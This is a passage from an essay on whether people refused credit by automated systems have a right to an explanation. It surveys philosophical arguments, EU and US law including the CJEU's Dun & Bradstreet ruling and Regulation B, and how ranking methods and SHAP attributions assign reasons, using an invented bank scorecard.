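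Vredenburgh has made an influential case for a right to explanation. Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, she treats rights as limits on what decision-makers may do. To establish a right, she must show that it protects an important and widely shared interest from a real threat, that it does so better than the alternatives would, and that the burdens it imposes are tolerable.

Vredenburgh calls this interest *informed self-advocacy*. People want to be able to have a say in the rules that govern them, adjust their behaviour to those rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. Josef K., in Kafka's novel *The Trial*, can do none of this because nobody tells him what he is charged with or how the court works. Vredenburgh argues that the interest matters a great deal in institutions that have power over people and that people can't reasonably avoid. She includes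 private institutions that distribute goods people can hardly do without, and in many societies credit is such a good. The power and complexity of these institutions also make them opaque, which threatens the interest where it matters most.

Vredenburgh also argues that people need explanations to protect this interest. Behm seems to be an exception, because he never received one and his friend's remark was still enough evidence for his father to file a complaint. Regulators can also gather evidence through audits. Vredenburgh replies that most people in Behm's position don't have a lawyer for a father. An applicant who learns that an employer rejected her over her credit score probably doesn't know that the employer took it as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful one. She needs to know why the employer considered the score relevant before she can object. If she wants to adjust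 her behaviour instead, she needs to know the rule and what generally causes people to meet it.

Tailoring an explanation to each person may be too expensive, but a simpler one may omit what she needs. Vredenburgh argues that decision-makers owe people only a general description of the rules and the reasons for them, and free expert help in using it. She supports this with the example of an Australian algorithm for detecting welfare fraud. It assumed that people earned their income evenly over the year, so many people with seasonal or irregular work received demands for money they did not owe. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct the mistakes without a detailed account of their own cases.

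The applicant with the missing card limit could do the same with the bank's points table. She would calculate a score of 230 and see that the bank should have approved her. She could not do this if the bank told her only that it prefers customers with low card balances. The argument therefore depends heavily on how general a description is allowed to be. Vredenburgh allows for more personal detail where the stakes are higher, and treats credit as high-stakes.

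Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases there is no such right. They consider a right to an explanation of a particular bureaucratic decision, a right based on the idea that citizens must be able to accept the principles behind the use of power, and a right to an account of a whole automated system. They argue that each is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to secure the benefits people want from it. They have a good point about faulty data, since a copy of her record might serve the applicant better than an explanation.

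Karlan and Kugelberg accept that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but they consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right. It is hard to see how anyone could be sure of that, because where people receive no explanations, nobody can count the decisions that only an explanation would expose. Huang and Grote add that the critics' alternatives, independent safety testing and Taylor's proposal to assess models' effects on society, would leave individuals with no part in their own cases.

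Cordasco and Véliz raise a different objection in a 2026 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*. People can use an explanation to defend their interests only if it is true and they can check it. In open-ended decisions, where the decision-maker has to discover the right criteria while deciding, they argue that requiring such explanations makes decisions less accurate, whether a person or a machine decides. They conclude that self-advocacy can't support a general right to an explanation, although legality, fairness or trust may require a full one in some cases. The objection has little force against the invented bank, which fixed its five factors and their points before the applicant filled in the form. It matters more for an employer who is still working out what makes a good manager.

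Other philosophers want the bank to explain itself but doubt that self-advocacy is a sufficient basis. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects*, argue that decision-makers owe people duties of consideration in both belief and action, and that using automated systems sometimes violates these duties. Such a duty would presumably hold even if the applicant did not plan to complain or reapply. Seth Lazar (2024) adds the legitimacy of public power, which Huang and Grote take to mean that institutions should set out their rules for using a model. This suits a welfare office better than a private bank. Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, start from trust and from informed consent, which they treat as an ongoing process.

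Dishaw (2025) also looks for a more basic ground than self-advocacy, and disagrees with Huang and Grote about justification. Dishaw holds that a decision-maker who justifies an algorithmic decision must give the reasons for that particular decision. If so, the bank would have to answer the applicant's doubts about fairness by saying why it was right to refuse her, not by giving test results for the whole scorecard.

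John Zerilli and co-authors objected in 2019 that people hold machines to a stricter standard than they hold each other, and this objection applies to all of these arguments. A loan officer can't fully explain her own thinking either. Vredenburgh can largely accept this, because her argument applies to any powerful institution, whether or not it uses algorithms. British guidance on workplace discipline, for example, already calls for employers to set clear rules and record their reasons. She thinks the requirements for algorithms should be at least as strict, partly because explaining them is less of a burden. Karlan and Kugelberg instead compare algorithms with similar areas of policy based on social and natural science, where they say nobody demands this much justification. A defender of the right could answer that a loan refusal singles out one person, who may be able to show that the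 bank has the wrong facts about her.

The comparison with human decision-makers can also suggest the opposite, that the same duty makes less sense for a machine. In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) find four purposes for giving reasons in law: to improve the decision, to help people challenge it, to respect the human agency of both sides, and to strengthen the decision-maker's authority. A judge who must write down her reasons is likely to think more carefully, but a scorecard adds up the same points whether or not anybody will explain them. Wasserman Rozen and her co-authors conclude that machine-generated explanations serve only the last purpose well, which is dangerous if they lead people to trust a system that doesn't deserve it. Their argument has less force if the bank's staff must also explain their part in the decision. The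 people who chose the five factors and set the cutoff at 220 may well take more care if they know they will have to explain those choices to the customers they turn away.

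## Describing how the decision was made

Besold and Uckelman criticise the bare "no" partly because it gives the applicant no insight into how the system reached it. They don't list what that insight would include, but a bank employee could do so by tracing the case from the application form to the refusal letter. The list would have six parts, each containing some information that is the same for everybody and some that concerns one applicant. The table adds two details to the invented refusal: the bank built its scorecard to predict which borrowers will fall three months behind within a year, and it gets four of the five facts from a credit bureau.

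| What to describe | For every applicant | For this applicant |
|---|---|---|
| The data and their sources | Four facts from the bureau; income from the form | Two years of credit history, a card balance at 85% of the limit, no missed payments, four recent applications; an income of €30,000 |
| What the model predicts | Whether a borrower will fall three months behind within a year | People with scores like hers do so more often than the bank accepts |
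| How the data affect the score | The points table | 20 + 15 + 100 + 50 + 10 = 195 |
| The cutoff | 220 | She is 25 points short |
| Fixed rules | The bank declines bankrupt applicants, for example, whatever their score | None applies to her |
| What people did | Staff chose the factors and set the points and the cutoff | Nobody looked at her file |

The applicant needs the sources so that she can get a wrong fact corrected. The bank can correct a mistyped income itself, but she has to ask the bureau to correct a wrong card limit, or the next lender will use the same figure. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) describes a consumer who wanted SCHUFA to correct its record of how long he had lived at his address. He reported that SCHUFA asked for a registration certificate, which he would have had to pay for, and did not tell him where its own figure came from.

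She also needs to know what the model predicts, because people easily mistake a credit score for a measure of wealth. Another consumer told advisers that he had more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts, and felt harmed by a SCHUFA score of 695. SCHUFA holds no data on savings, so the money could not have raised his score. If he had been told what the score predicts, he might still have thought it unfair, but he would have known what to object to.

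If the bank leaves its fixed rules out of the letter, the rest can mislead. A bankrupt applicant with 300 points would learn nothing useful from reading how her card balance affected her score, since the bank would have refused her whatever her score.

### The system in general and the single decision

In *What goes into an explanation?*, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), makes a similar distinction. "Process-based" explanations cover how an organisation designed and ran its system, while "outcome-based" explanations cover what happened in a particular case. The names can be confusing because the steps that led to one person's refusal belong under "outcome-based".

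The ICO also sorts explanations into six kinds by subject. A *rationale* explanation gives the reasons for a decision in plain language, and a *data* explanation covers the data used and their sources. A *responsibility* explanation covers who developed and manages the system and whom to ask for a human review. These three cover most of the table. The other three, *fairness*, *safety and performance*, and *impact*, mostly concern whether the organisation should be using the system at all, and the ICO thinks impact explanations often work best before the decision. The guidance now carries a notice about Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 but still includes all six kinds. The ICO does not expect every person to receive all of them.

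Under "rationale", the ICO wants organisations to show how their reasoning takes account of a person's specific circumstances. This is awkward for the invented bank, which can truthfully say only that it looked at five facts and checked its fixed rules.

With a general account, the applicant can judge the bank's rules and, if the account is detailed enough, apply them to herself, but she can't learn what information the bank used about her. If the bureau had no record of her true card limit, she could tell from the points table that something had gone wrong, but she would have to see the 85 percent figure in her own record to find out what.

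An account of her case alone has the opposite weakness. Suppose the bank sent her only the five numbers that make up her score. She might conclude that her credit applications lowered her score the most, because 10 is the lowest number. But that factor is worth at most 40 points, while she got only 15 of a possible 90 points for her card balance. She also couldn't tell whether the bank gives the same points to other people with the same record.

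Companies tend to send the general account, which they can write once and reuse. In May 2023 Berlin's data protection authority fined Deutsche Kreditbank €300,000, according to Enforcement Tracker, after the bank's software refused a credit card to a customer with a high income and a good credit history. MTR Legal's *Bank fined for GDPR breach* reports that when he asked why, the bank described its scoring procedure in general terms and did not address his case. In 2025 Hamburg's authority fined another financial company €492,000 over automated credit card refusals. That company had answered its customers with boilerplate, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*. Some of the consumers in the cases that vzbv collected also complained that SCHUFA answered specific questions about their scores with general explanations.

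### A refusal over €10 a month

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on how much a company has to say about how an automated decision was made. A phone company had refused an Austrian woman, known in the case as CK, a mobile contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy.

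CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the bureau to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. The bureau went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected anything it had not already told her. It had given her a score and said that the calculation gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court decided that this was not enough for her to understand how the bureau had reached the score.

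After CK won, the bureau told her nothing more, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, found that the bureau had already met its duty. She sued again, and the Vienna judges noticed that the score the bureau had shown her indicated very good credit, yet the assessment behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. Even a perfect explanation of the score would not have helped her understand the refusal, because the refusal came from a different assessment.

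The Vienna court asked the CJEU what the bureau had to explain to CK. The CJEU answered that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. The word "actually" matters here because, if the Vienna court confirms that there were two assessments, the bureau must explain how it produced the one that counted against her and why it differed from the one she saw.

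German consumers have had a similar problem. SCHUFA describes its new score as the first that is the same for the person and for the company. But according to SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*, only about a quarter of the companies that had used its older industry scores had switched to the new one, and it expected about half to have done so by the end of 2026. A customer of one of the other companies could therefore look up her new score and check every point of it, even though the company never used that score.

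The CJEU based the right to an explanation on its purpose. The GDPR lets a person who faces a fully automated decision state her point of view and contest the decision, and she can't do either properly without understanding the reasons for it. The right is therefore designed for contesting more than for recourse. The company must describe the process clearly enough for her to understand which of her personal data it used, even if the calculations are complex. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must understand "how they have been used". Those words are missing from the same passage in the provisional English judgment, and the press release isn't binding. But the addition fits the ruling, since listing the data that went into a procedure doesn't explain the procedure.

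### Why the full formula fails as well

In CK's case, the CJEU held that a company does not meet its duty to explain an automated decision merely by handing over a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

The invented scorecard shows why. A mathematician could write it like this:

*S* = *w*<sub>1</sub>(*b*<sub>1</sub>(*x*<sub>1</sub>)) + *w*<sub>2</sub>(*b*<sub>2</sub>(*x*<sub>2</sub>)) + … + *w*<sub>5</sub>(*b*<sub>5</sub>(*x*<sub>5</sub>)), and the bank refuses if *S* < 220.

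Here each *x* is a fact about the applicant, *b* puts the fact into a band, and *w* gives the points for that band. With the bands and their eighteen point values attached, the formula is complete and exact, but most customers could not use it. Many of them could work out their own scores from the points table, which contains the same information.

A record of every step would be worse. The bank's software may carry out hundreds of operations on one application, such as checking the date of birth, contacting the bureau and converting the card balance into a percentage. The line that gives 15 points for the balance is somewhere among them. The applicant can't pick out the facts that led to the refusal, so she can't work out what to challenge, just as she couldn't if she were given a bare "no" without those facts.

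The problem gets worse as models use more criteria. SCHUFA previously used 250, according to IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany's SCHUFA credit score system?*, and few people would read a table that long. For such cases, the CJEU said the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. In the invented case, the bank might write that the applicant would have scored 230 if her card balance had been 40 percent of her limit. The Swiss banking-law centre CDBF calls this a good method in *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*. But it fills in only part of the table, because the applicant would not learn where the bank got the 85 percent, whether a fixed rule applied to her or whether anybody read her file.

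Lawyers still disagree about whether people can demand the weights, meaning how much each fact counted. The expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK should receive at least the data about her, the formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. For the invented scorecard, these are the points table and the applicant's own record. The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list. Recent ECL's consumer-law blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) concludes that consumers are still not entitled to get this information directly.

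A German regional court went further two months later. LG Bayreuth's *Endurteil v. 29.04.2025* (2025) ordered a credit bureau to tell a woman which scores it had passed on, which of her data it had used, and how and with what weight each item had counted. The court held that general principles of calculation were not enough. Other courts need not follow this lower court's decision, but the explanation it requires gives people far more information they can use. A bank whose model has five factors has no good reason to leave out the weights for brevity, but a complete list of 250 weights would probably fail the CJEU's requirement that an explanation be concise.

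### The process part of the letter

The invented bank could describe its decision in about the length of an ordinary business letter:

> We have refused your loan application. A computer scored it, and no member of our staff looked at it first. The score estimates how likely people with records like yours are to fall three months behind on a loan within a year. It adds up points for five facts. We took your income of €30,000 from your form, and it earned 50 of 90 points. The credit bureau gave us the other four facts: you have had credit for two years (20 of 80 points), your card balance is 85 percent of your limit (15 of 90), you have missed no payments in two years (100 of 100), and you have made four credit applications in six months (10 of 40). Your total is 195, and we lend at 220 or more. The enclosed table shows the points for every possible answer. We also refuse some people under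 fixed rules, for example because of bankruptcy, but none of these rules applied to you. If any of these facts is wrong, please tell us, and tell the bureau if the fact came from there. You can also ask our review team to look at your application again and consider anything you wish to add. The team will reply within two weeks.

The applicant with the missing card limit would see 85 percent and know at once what to dispute. The bank has not yet identified the main causes of the refusal, which a US lender would have to do, or justified its use of card balances.

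A bank that buys its scores from a bureau may not know how the bureau calculates them, in which case it could not write this letter. In an earlier case about SCHUFA, the CJEU decided that a bureau's scoring can itself count as the automated decision if the score largely determines whether the customer gets a contract. That is why CK could demand an explanation from Dun & Bradstreet and not just from the phone company. An applicant may therefore have to write to two companies and combine their answers herself.

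### Two other European rights

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive makes this easier, because Article 18(8) puts the duty on the lender. Guillem Izquierdo writes in *Los derechos del consumidor* that a consumer can obtain an explanation of the credit assessment, express her point of view, and ask for a review of the assessment and its outcome. According to the text reproduced on the legal site Lawplayer, the explanation must be "clear and comprehensible" and cover the logic and risks of the automated processing. The right applies whenever the assessment "involves" automated processing, so a lender can't avoid it by having an employee sign off on the score.

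Member states had to pass the necessary laws by 20 November 2025. Germany missed this deadline. The Bundestag's committee report on the bill, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), dates from April 2026. The German law also includes a new provision on credit scoring, which was due to take effect in November 2026. vzbv welcomed the provision but doubted it would be enough to solve the problems consumers had reported.

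Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives a person the right to ask whoever used a high-risk AI system to explain the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision, if it significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision need not be fully automated, but the right applies only where no other EU law provides it. Credit assessment is one of the high-risk uses, and National Law Review lists it among those whose rules lawmakers postponed from August 2026 to December 2027.

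It is unclear whether this postponement affects Article 86. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so it falls under the general starting date of 2 August 2026, which the amended *Article 113* keeps. But the rule that classifies credit models as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections, so a bank could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk until December 2027 and that Article 86 does not yet cover any. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to the systems listed in an annex to the Act, which already includes credit scoring.

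The European Union also exempted most high-risk systems already in use before the new date, unless their design changes significantly. A private bank that keeps its old scorecard might therefore never have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86. For now, the GDPR and the credit directive give the applicant a firmer basis for her request.

### Secrecy and gaming

Companies have two main objections to describing their process. One is that competitors could copy the model. EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is not generally known, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A scorecard can meet all three conditions.

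According to the CJEU, trade secrets can limit what a person receives but do not justify telling her nothing. A company that relies on secrecy must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much she may see. An Austrian law generally denied people access where it would endanger a trade secret, and the CJEU held that EU law rules out such a blanket exception. Austrian authorities and courts must now disregard that law, according to datenschutz notizen, and the data protection authority has written to the industry's professional association about the judgment.

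The same procedure applies to other people's data. The Vienna court's expert wanted CK to receive a list of scores from the same calculation, covering the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether the bureau had told her the truth. Such a list could expose strangers' credit records. An authority can examine it without passing it on, but CK, who had already waited years for a decision that nobody enforced, would then have to trust the authority's word.

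Sending the letter without the enclosed table would do little to protect a bank's scorecard. Each letter gives the points for one band of each factor, and no factor has more than four bands, so a competitor could learn all eighteen values from the letters of four suitably different customers. The bank has to choose between telling customers their points and keeping the points secret.

SCHUFA's decision to publish its points suggests that a bureau can survive without keeping them secret. This is limited evidence, because a competitor with the same table would still lack SCHUFA's data on about 68 million people. A small lender whose main advantage is a better model has more to lose. But it could still tell the applicant which facts it used, where it got them, what the cutoff was and whether anybody read her file, without letting a competitor rebuild the model.

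The other objection is that applicants will game the system, and the invented table would let them. If the applicant falsely stated an income of €45,000, she would gain 25 points and reach exactly 220. The bank can prevent this by asking for a payslip, which it should do anyway. She could also ask her card company to raise her limit by three-quarters. Her balance would fall to just under 49 percent of the limit and her score would rise to 230, although she would owe as much as before. This is a real problem for the bank, because this ratio would predict repayment less well if many people did the same. The bank could measure her card debt against her income instead, or withhold the exact bands and tell her only that a lower balance helps.

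The applicant can't game other factors. She can't lengthen her past credit history, and if she avoids missing payments to improve her score, she is doing what the bank wants.

Customers may have more reason to worry about this than lenders do. vzbv found people who felt forced to consider their score before changing banks or suppliers, even for a cheaper contract. One man complained that he lost points because he regularly compared prices and switched. If a company kept such a criterion secret, people would still lose points whenever they switched, and they would not know why, though the company could argue that they would no longer arrange their lives around it.

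## Naming the factors that counted most

The letter lists five facts and the points for each, but the applicant must work out which of them contributed most to the refusal. An American lender would have to tell her. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a federal law against discrimination in lending, entitles refused applicants to the reasons, and Regulation B sets out how lenders must give them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the main federal agency responsible for both.

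The central rule, section 1002.9(b)(2) in CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, requires the reasons a lender gives an applicant to be specific and to be the principal ones. The lender can't write only that she fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. It would therefore break the rule by writing only "the algorithm rejected your application" or "you scored 195 and needed 220."

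The lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell her the outcome. It can include the reasons or tell her that she may ask for them within the next 60 days. If she asks, it has 30 days to answer.

### Reasons without an explanation

The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, its official commentary on the rule, requires that the reasons accurately describe factors the lender actually scored and include every factor that was a principal reason. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but thinks that more than four are unlikely to help. If a fixed rule caused the refusal, such as a rule against lending to bankrupt applicants, the lender must name the fact that triggered the rule. If the applicant passed the scorecard and an employee then turned her down, the reasons must come from what the employee considered.

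Under the commentary, a lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant." For example, it may write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence."

The invented bank could therefore meet the American standard with a very short list:

> Length of credit history. Card balance as a share of the limit. Number of recent credit applications.

This is far better than a bare "no", because the applicant now knows which parts of her record to check. But she doesn't learn that the bank recorded her balance as 85 percent of her limit, how many points she lost for it, or how far she was from the cutoff. She can probably guess that a high balance counted against her, but other factors are harder to guess. The commentary gives "age of automobile" as an example of a reason that a lender must disclose even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with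 repaying a loan. An applicant given that reason wouldn't know whether her car was too old or too new.

American law thus requires reasons but not an explanation, whereas the CJEU requires a company to make its procedure intelligible to the person affected. Like the latecomer who says "traffic", an American lender relies on what its reader already knows. This works well enough if the reader understands credit scoring but badly if she doesn't, and the lender has no duty to find out whether she does.

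If a lender uses a credit score from a bureau, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to tell the applicant the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of inquiries is one of them. The CFPB does not accept this list in place of the reasons for the refusal. The key factors explain the bureau's score, and the lender may have refused her for something else, such as her income.

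### The rules for complex models

In a May 2022 circular, a statement of policy for the agencies that enforce the law, the CFPB said that lenders had to give specific reasons whatever technology they used, including models they did not understand. It rejected the excuse that a model was too complicated for the lender to identify the principal reasons.

In September 2023, a second circular, CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), told lenders that they could not simply pick the closest match from the checklist of common reasons in the CFPB's sample forms. If a model rejected an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason, even if the lender saw her profession as a sign of future income. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shopped, it would probably have to give details such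 as the type of shop, not just "purchasing history".

The CFPB said the duty to state reasons is meant to help prevent and expose discrimination, and to let people improve their credit or correct a lender's mistakes. It added in the circular that because a lender doesn't have to explain how a factor relates to repayment, naming the factor exactly may matter even more when the connection isn't obvious.

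The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The circulars never imposed legal requirements of their own, and the act, the regulation and the commentary remain in place. The second circular's warning against ticking the nearest reason on a form came from Regulation B itself. But lenders and applicants lost the worked examples and the clearest official view of how specific a reason from a complex model has to be. An applicant who is rejected because of their profession but told "insufficient projected income" can no longer cite a current federal document that discusses that case, although the rule requiring accurate reasons still applies.

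Neither the withdrawn circulars nor the commentary tells a lender how to find the principal reasons inside a model that is hard to understand.

### Colorado's additional duties

Colorado will add its own requirements on 1 January 2027. Governor Jared Polis signed the law on 14 May 2026, according to Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). It replaces the state's 2024 AI act and covers software that materially influences decisions about credit, jobs, housing and several other important matters. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) gives a company 30 days after a decision against someone to describe in plain language the decision and the software's role in it. The company must also tell the person how to find out what kinds of data it used and where they came from, how to correct errors, and how to request a human review, which it must offer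 only as far as is commercially reasonable.

The act's list of disclosures doesn't include principal reasons. The Colorado Department of Law added them in August 2026, in its draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026). The draft follows the federal rule closely, but it treats "credit score and length of employment" as specific enough. Citing a credit score is not much more informative than "you failed to reach a qualifying score". The draft partly makes up for this by requiring a company that relied on a score to disclose it and identify the personal data behind it. Under the draft, a company also breaks the law if it can't accurately explain the principal reasons, so a lender could not defend itself by saying its model was too complex.

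For a refused personal loan, the August draft would accept the federal notice if the lender added instructions for getting more information and using the new rights. The draft doesn't mention adding a description of the software's role. But the act accepts a federal notice only if it also meets the state's disclosure requirements, which include that description, so a cautious bank would add it.

The department revised the draft on 6 October. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that companies would have to name every data source and disclose a person's final score on request, which might help others reconstruct the model. The Chamber also wants the state to exempt tools that apply preset criteria, including if-then cutoffs. A bank might then claim that its scorecard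 wasn't covered because it only compares a total with a cutoff of 220. That would be odd, since a refusal by scorecard is among the easiest automated decisions to explain.

Colorado's attorney general had to adopt final rules by 1 January, according to the office's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The law firm blog Byte Back (2026) pointed out that the act's own duties apply from that date even if the rules are late. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI might delay those duties, but on 20 November *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave 1 January as the start date.

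California's new rules on automated decisions begin the same day. They cover fewer systems, because they apply only to software that substantially replaces human decision-making, but they come closer to requiring an explanation. According to Zweifel-Keegan, a person can find out how the system processed her information to produce its output, including the parameters, and how the business used that output.

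### Two accepted rankings that disagree

If the bank is American, it can choose which factors to name by either of two methods that the CFPB's commentary accepts for scorecards. In both, the bank compares the applicant's points for each factor with an average and picks the factors on which she fell furthest below it. The bank can take the average over applicants whose total scores were at or slightly above the cutoff, or over all applicants. It may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

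The next table applies both methods to the invented refusal, using invented averages. The last column uses a simpler method, measuring how far she fell below the maximum for each factor.

| Factor | Her points | Against applicants just above the cutoff | Against all applicants | Against the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 20 | 30 below 50 | 25 below 45 | 60 below 80 |
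| Card balance | 15 | 20 below 35 | 45 below 60 | 75 below 90 |
| Missed payments | 100 | 30 above 70 | 20 above 80 | Equal to 100 |
| Income | 50 | 5 above 45 | 5 below 55 | 40 below 90 |
| Credit applications | 10 | 10 below 20 | 15 below 25 | 30 below 40 |
| Total | 195 | 25 below 220 | 70 below 265 | 205 below 400 |

The applicant's short credit history counted most against her when she was compared with people who had narrowly qualified for a loan, but her card balance counted most when she was compared with everyone who applied. The bank could list either factor first and comply with the regulation, although the applicant might act very differently depending on which one it listed. She could start paying down her card this month, but she can only wait for her credit history to get longer.

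Both lists are true, but they explain different things. The first explains why the bank refused her when it accepted others, and its points add up to 25, exactly how many more she needed for a loan. The second explains why her score is lower than most. She asked about a refusal, so the first seems closer to what she wanted to know.

But people just above the cutoff are an unusual group. In this example they average only 35 points for their card balances, against 60 for all applicants, and weak balances are probably one reason they only just passed. Comparing the applicant with them makes the applicant's own balance look less important than it is. If every borrower near the cutoff had a high balance, the method would not list card balance at all.

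Measuring from the maximum has a worse fault, which is that it tends to favour the factors with the most points available, whether or not most people get those points. If the bank gave three reasons using this method, it would name her income, even though she has more points for income than the average applicant just above the cutoff. It would leave out her four credit applications, which rank third in both of the accepted rankings. It is doubtful whether the results count as "substantially similar".

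Even with an accepted method, someone has to decide how many reasons to list. The applicant's points for income are 5 below the average for all applicants. The bank could list income as a fourth principal reason or omit it as too small.

### Dividing a score into shares

These methods require each factor to have its own points. A neural network combines the factors, so it has no separate points for each one to compare with an average. A lender using such a model needs a feature attribution method, which divides the model's output among the factors it used.

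The best known of these methods, SHAP, builds on the work of the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 worked out how to divide the gains from a joint effort among the participants. Lundberg and Lee (2017) adapted his solution to explain a model's output in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP treats the facts about an applicant as the participants and her score as the gain they produce together.

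Imagine that the bank learns the applicant's facts one at a time. Before it learns any of them, its best guess at her score is the average for the comparison group. Each new fact moves the guess up or down, until all the facts are in and the guess equals her actual score. How far one fact moves the guess may depend on which facts came before it, so the method averages over every possible order. With five facts there are 120 orders. The share of factor *i* is:

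φ<sub>*i*</sub> = Σ<sub>*S*</sub> [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *n* is the number of factors, and the sum runs over every group *S* of factors that doesn't include *i*. *v*(*S*) is the average score the model returns when the factors in *S* have the applicant's values and the others take values from the comparison group. The second bracket is the change in that average score when factor *i* is added to *S*. The first bracket is the proportion of all orderings of the factors in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*.

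For the invented scorecard, the formula reduces to a subtraction. Write *p*<sub>*i*</sub> for the applicant's points on factor *i* and *a*<sub>*i*</sub> for the group's average. Because the scorecard only adds up points, *v*(*S*) is her own points for the factors in *S* plus the average points for the rest. When factor *i* joins the group, *p*<sub>*i*</sub> replaces *a*<sub>*i*</sub> and nothing else changes. The second bracket is then *p*<sub>*i*</sub> − *a*<sub>*i*</sub> for every group *S*. The first brackets add up to 1, so:

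φ<sub>*i*</sub> = *p*<sub>*i*</sub> − *a*<sub>*i*</sub>

When the bank compares her with all applicants, her SHAP shares are the same as in the table: −25 for history, −45 for her card balance, +20 for missed payments, −5 for income and −15 for applications. They add up to −70, the difference between her score of 195 and the average of 265. If the bank compares her with applicants just above the cutoff, SHAP gives the figures in the table's other column. The bank therefore can't use SHAP to decide which of the two rankings to send, because it has to choose a comparison group before it can calculate the shares.

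The result also depends on how the software fills in facts it hasn't yet taken into account. The subtraction above holds if the software draws them from the comparison group regardless of the facts already known. Some versions instead use values typical of people who share the known facts. If people with short histories also tend to have high card balances, learning that her history is short already lowers the points expected for her balance. Some of the blame then moves from one factor to the other, even though the scorecard and the applicant haven't changed.

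### When factors depend on each other

Suppose the bank changed its scorecard to deduct another 20 points from anyone who had both a card balance above 75 percent of the limit and four or more recent applications. Neither fact alone triggers the deduction, so when the applicant is compared with a customer who has neither problem, the Shapley formula assigns 10 points to each. That is a reasonable way to divide blame, but a poor guide to what she would gain by changing something, because fixing either problem would restore all 20 points.

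Sometimes the shares hide the cause of a refusal altogether. A lender that distrusts short credit records might use a model that gives 210 points to everyone with less than three years of history. People with longer histories get 240 if they have missed no payments and 120 if they have missed any. The cutoff is again 220, and the four combinations of history length and payment record are equally common, so the average score is 195.

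An applicant with a short history and no missed payments gets 210, and the lender refuses her. Her history is the whole reason. With a longer one she would have scored 240, while her payment record made no difference, because she would have scored 210 with missed payments too. But consider the two orders in which the lender could learn these facts:

| Order | Change for short history | Change for no missed payments |
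|---|---|---|
| History first | From 195 to 210: +15 | From 210 to 210: 0 |
| Payments first | From 225 to 210: −15 | From 195 to 225: +30 |
| Average (the share) | 0 | +15 |

The method gives a share of zero to the only fact that mattered and a positive share to the other, which had no effect. A lender looking for factors with negative shares would find none, so it would have no reason to state in its letter.

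A defender of SHAP could say that the shares correctly account for the 15 points by which her score exceeds the average, and that the mistake is to read them as reasons for a refusal. If the lender instead compares her with the customers it accepts, who all have long histories and no missed payments, her history gets −30 and her payments get zero, which is the right answer. But even on this defence, a lender can calculate every share correctly and still send a misleading letter because it chose an unsuitable comparison group.

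Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025) are more critical in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*. They start from earlier findings that, for some models, even exact SHAP scores mislead people about which features had more influence. They keep Shapley's formula but replace the average score in *v*(*S*) with a different quantity, which avoids the known failures. These examples don't establish how often such failures occur in the models lenders use.

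The Equifax team's constraint, that each fact must always push the score in the same direction, would help with only part of the problem. It would rule out the last model, in which a longer history raises the score of people who pay on time and lowers the score of those who don't. But it would allow the model with the extra 20-point penalty, so the shares could still understate what the applicant could gain.

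Examining every group of factors also becomes impractical in larger models. One of Equifax's models has thirty factors, which can form more than a billion groups. Programmers have found exact shortcuts for some types of model. For others, the software examines only a sample of the groups, so factors that are nearly tied can switch places in the ranking from one run to the next.

### How far the methods disagree

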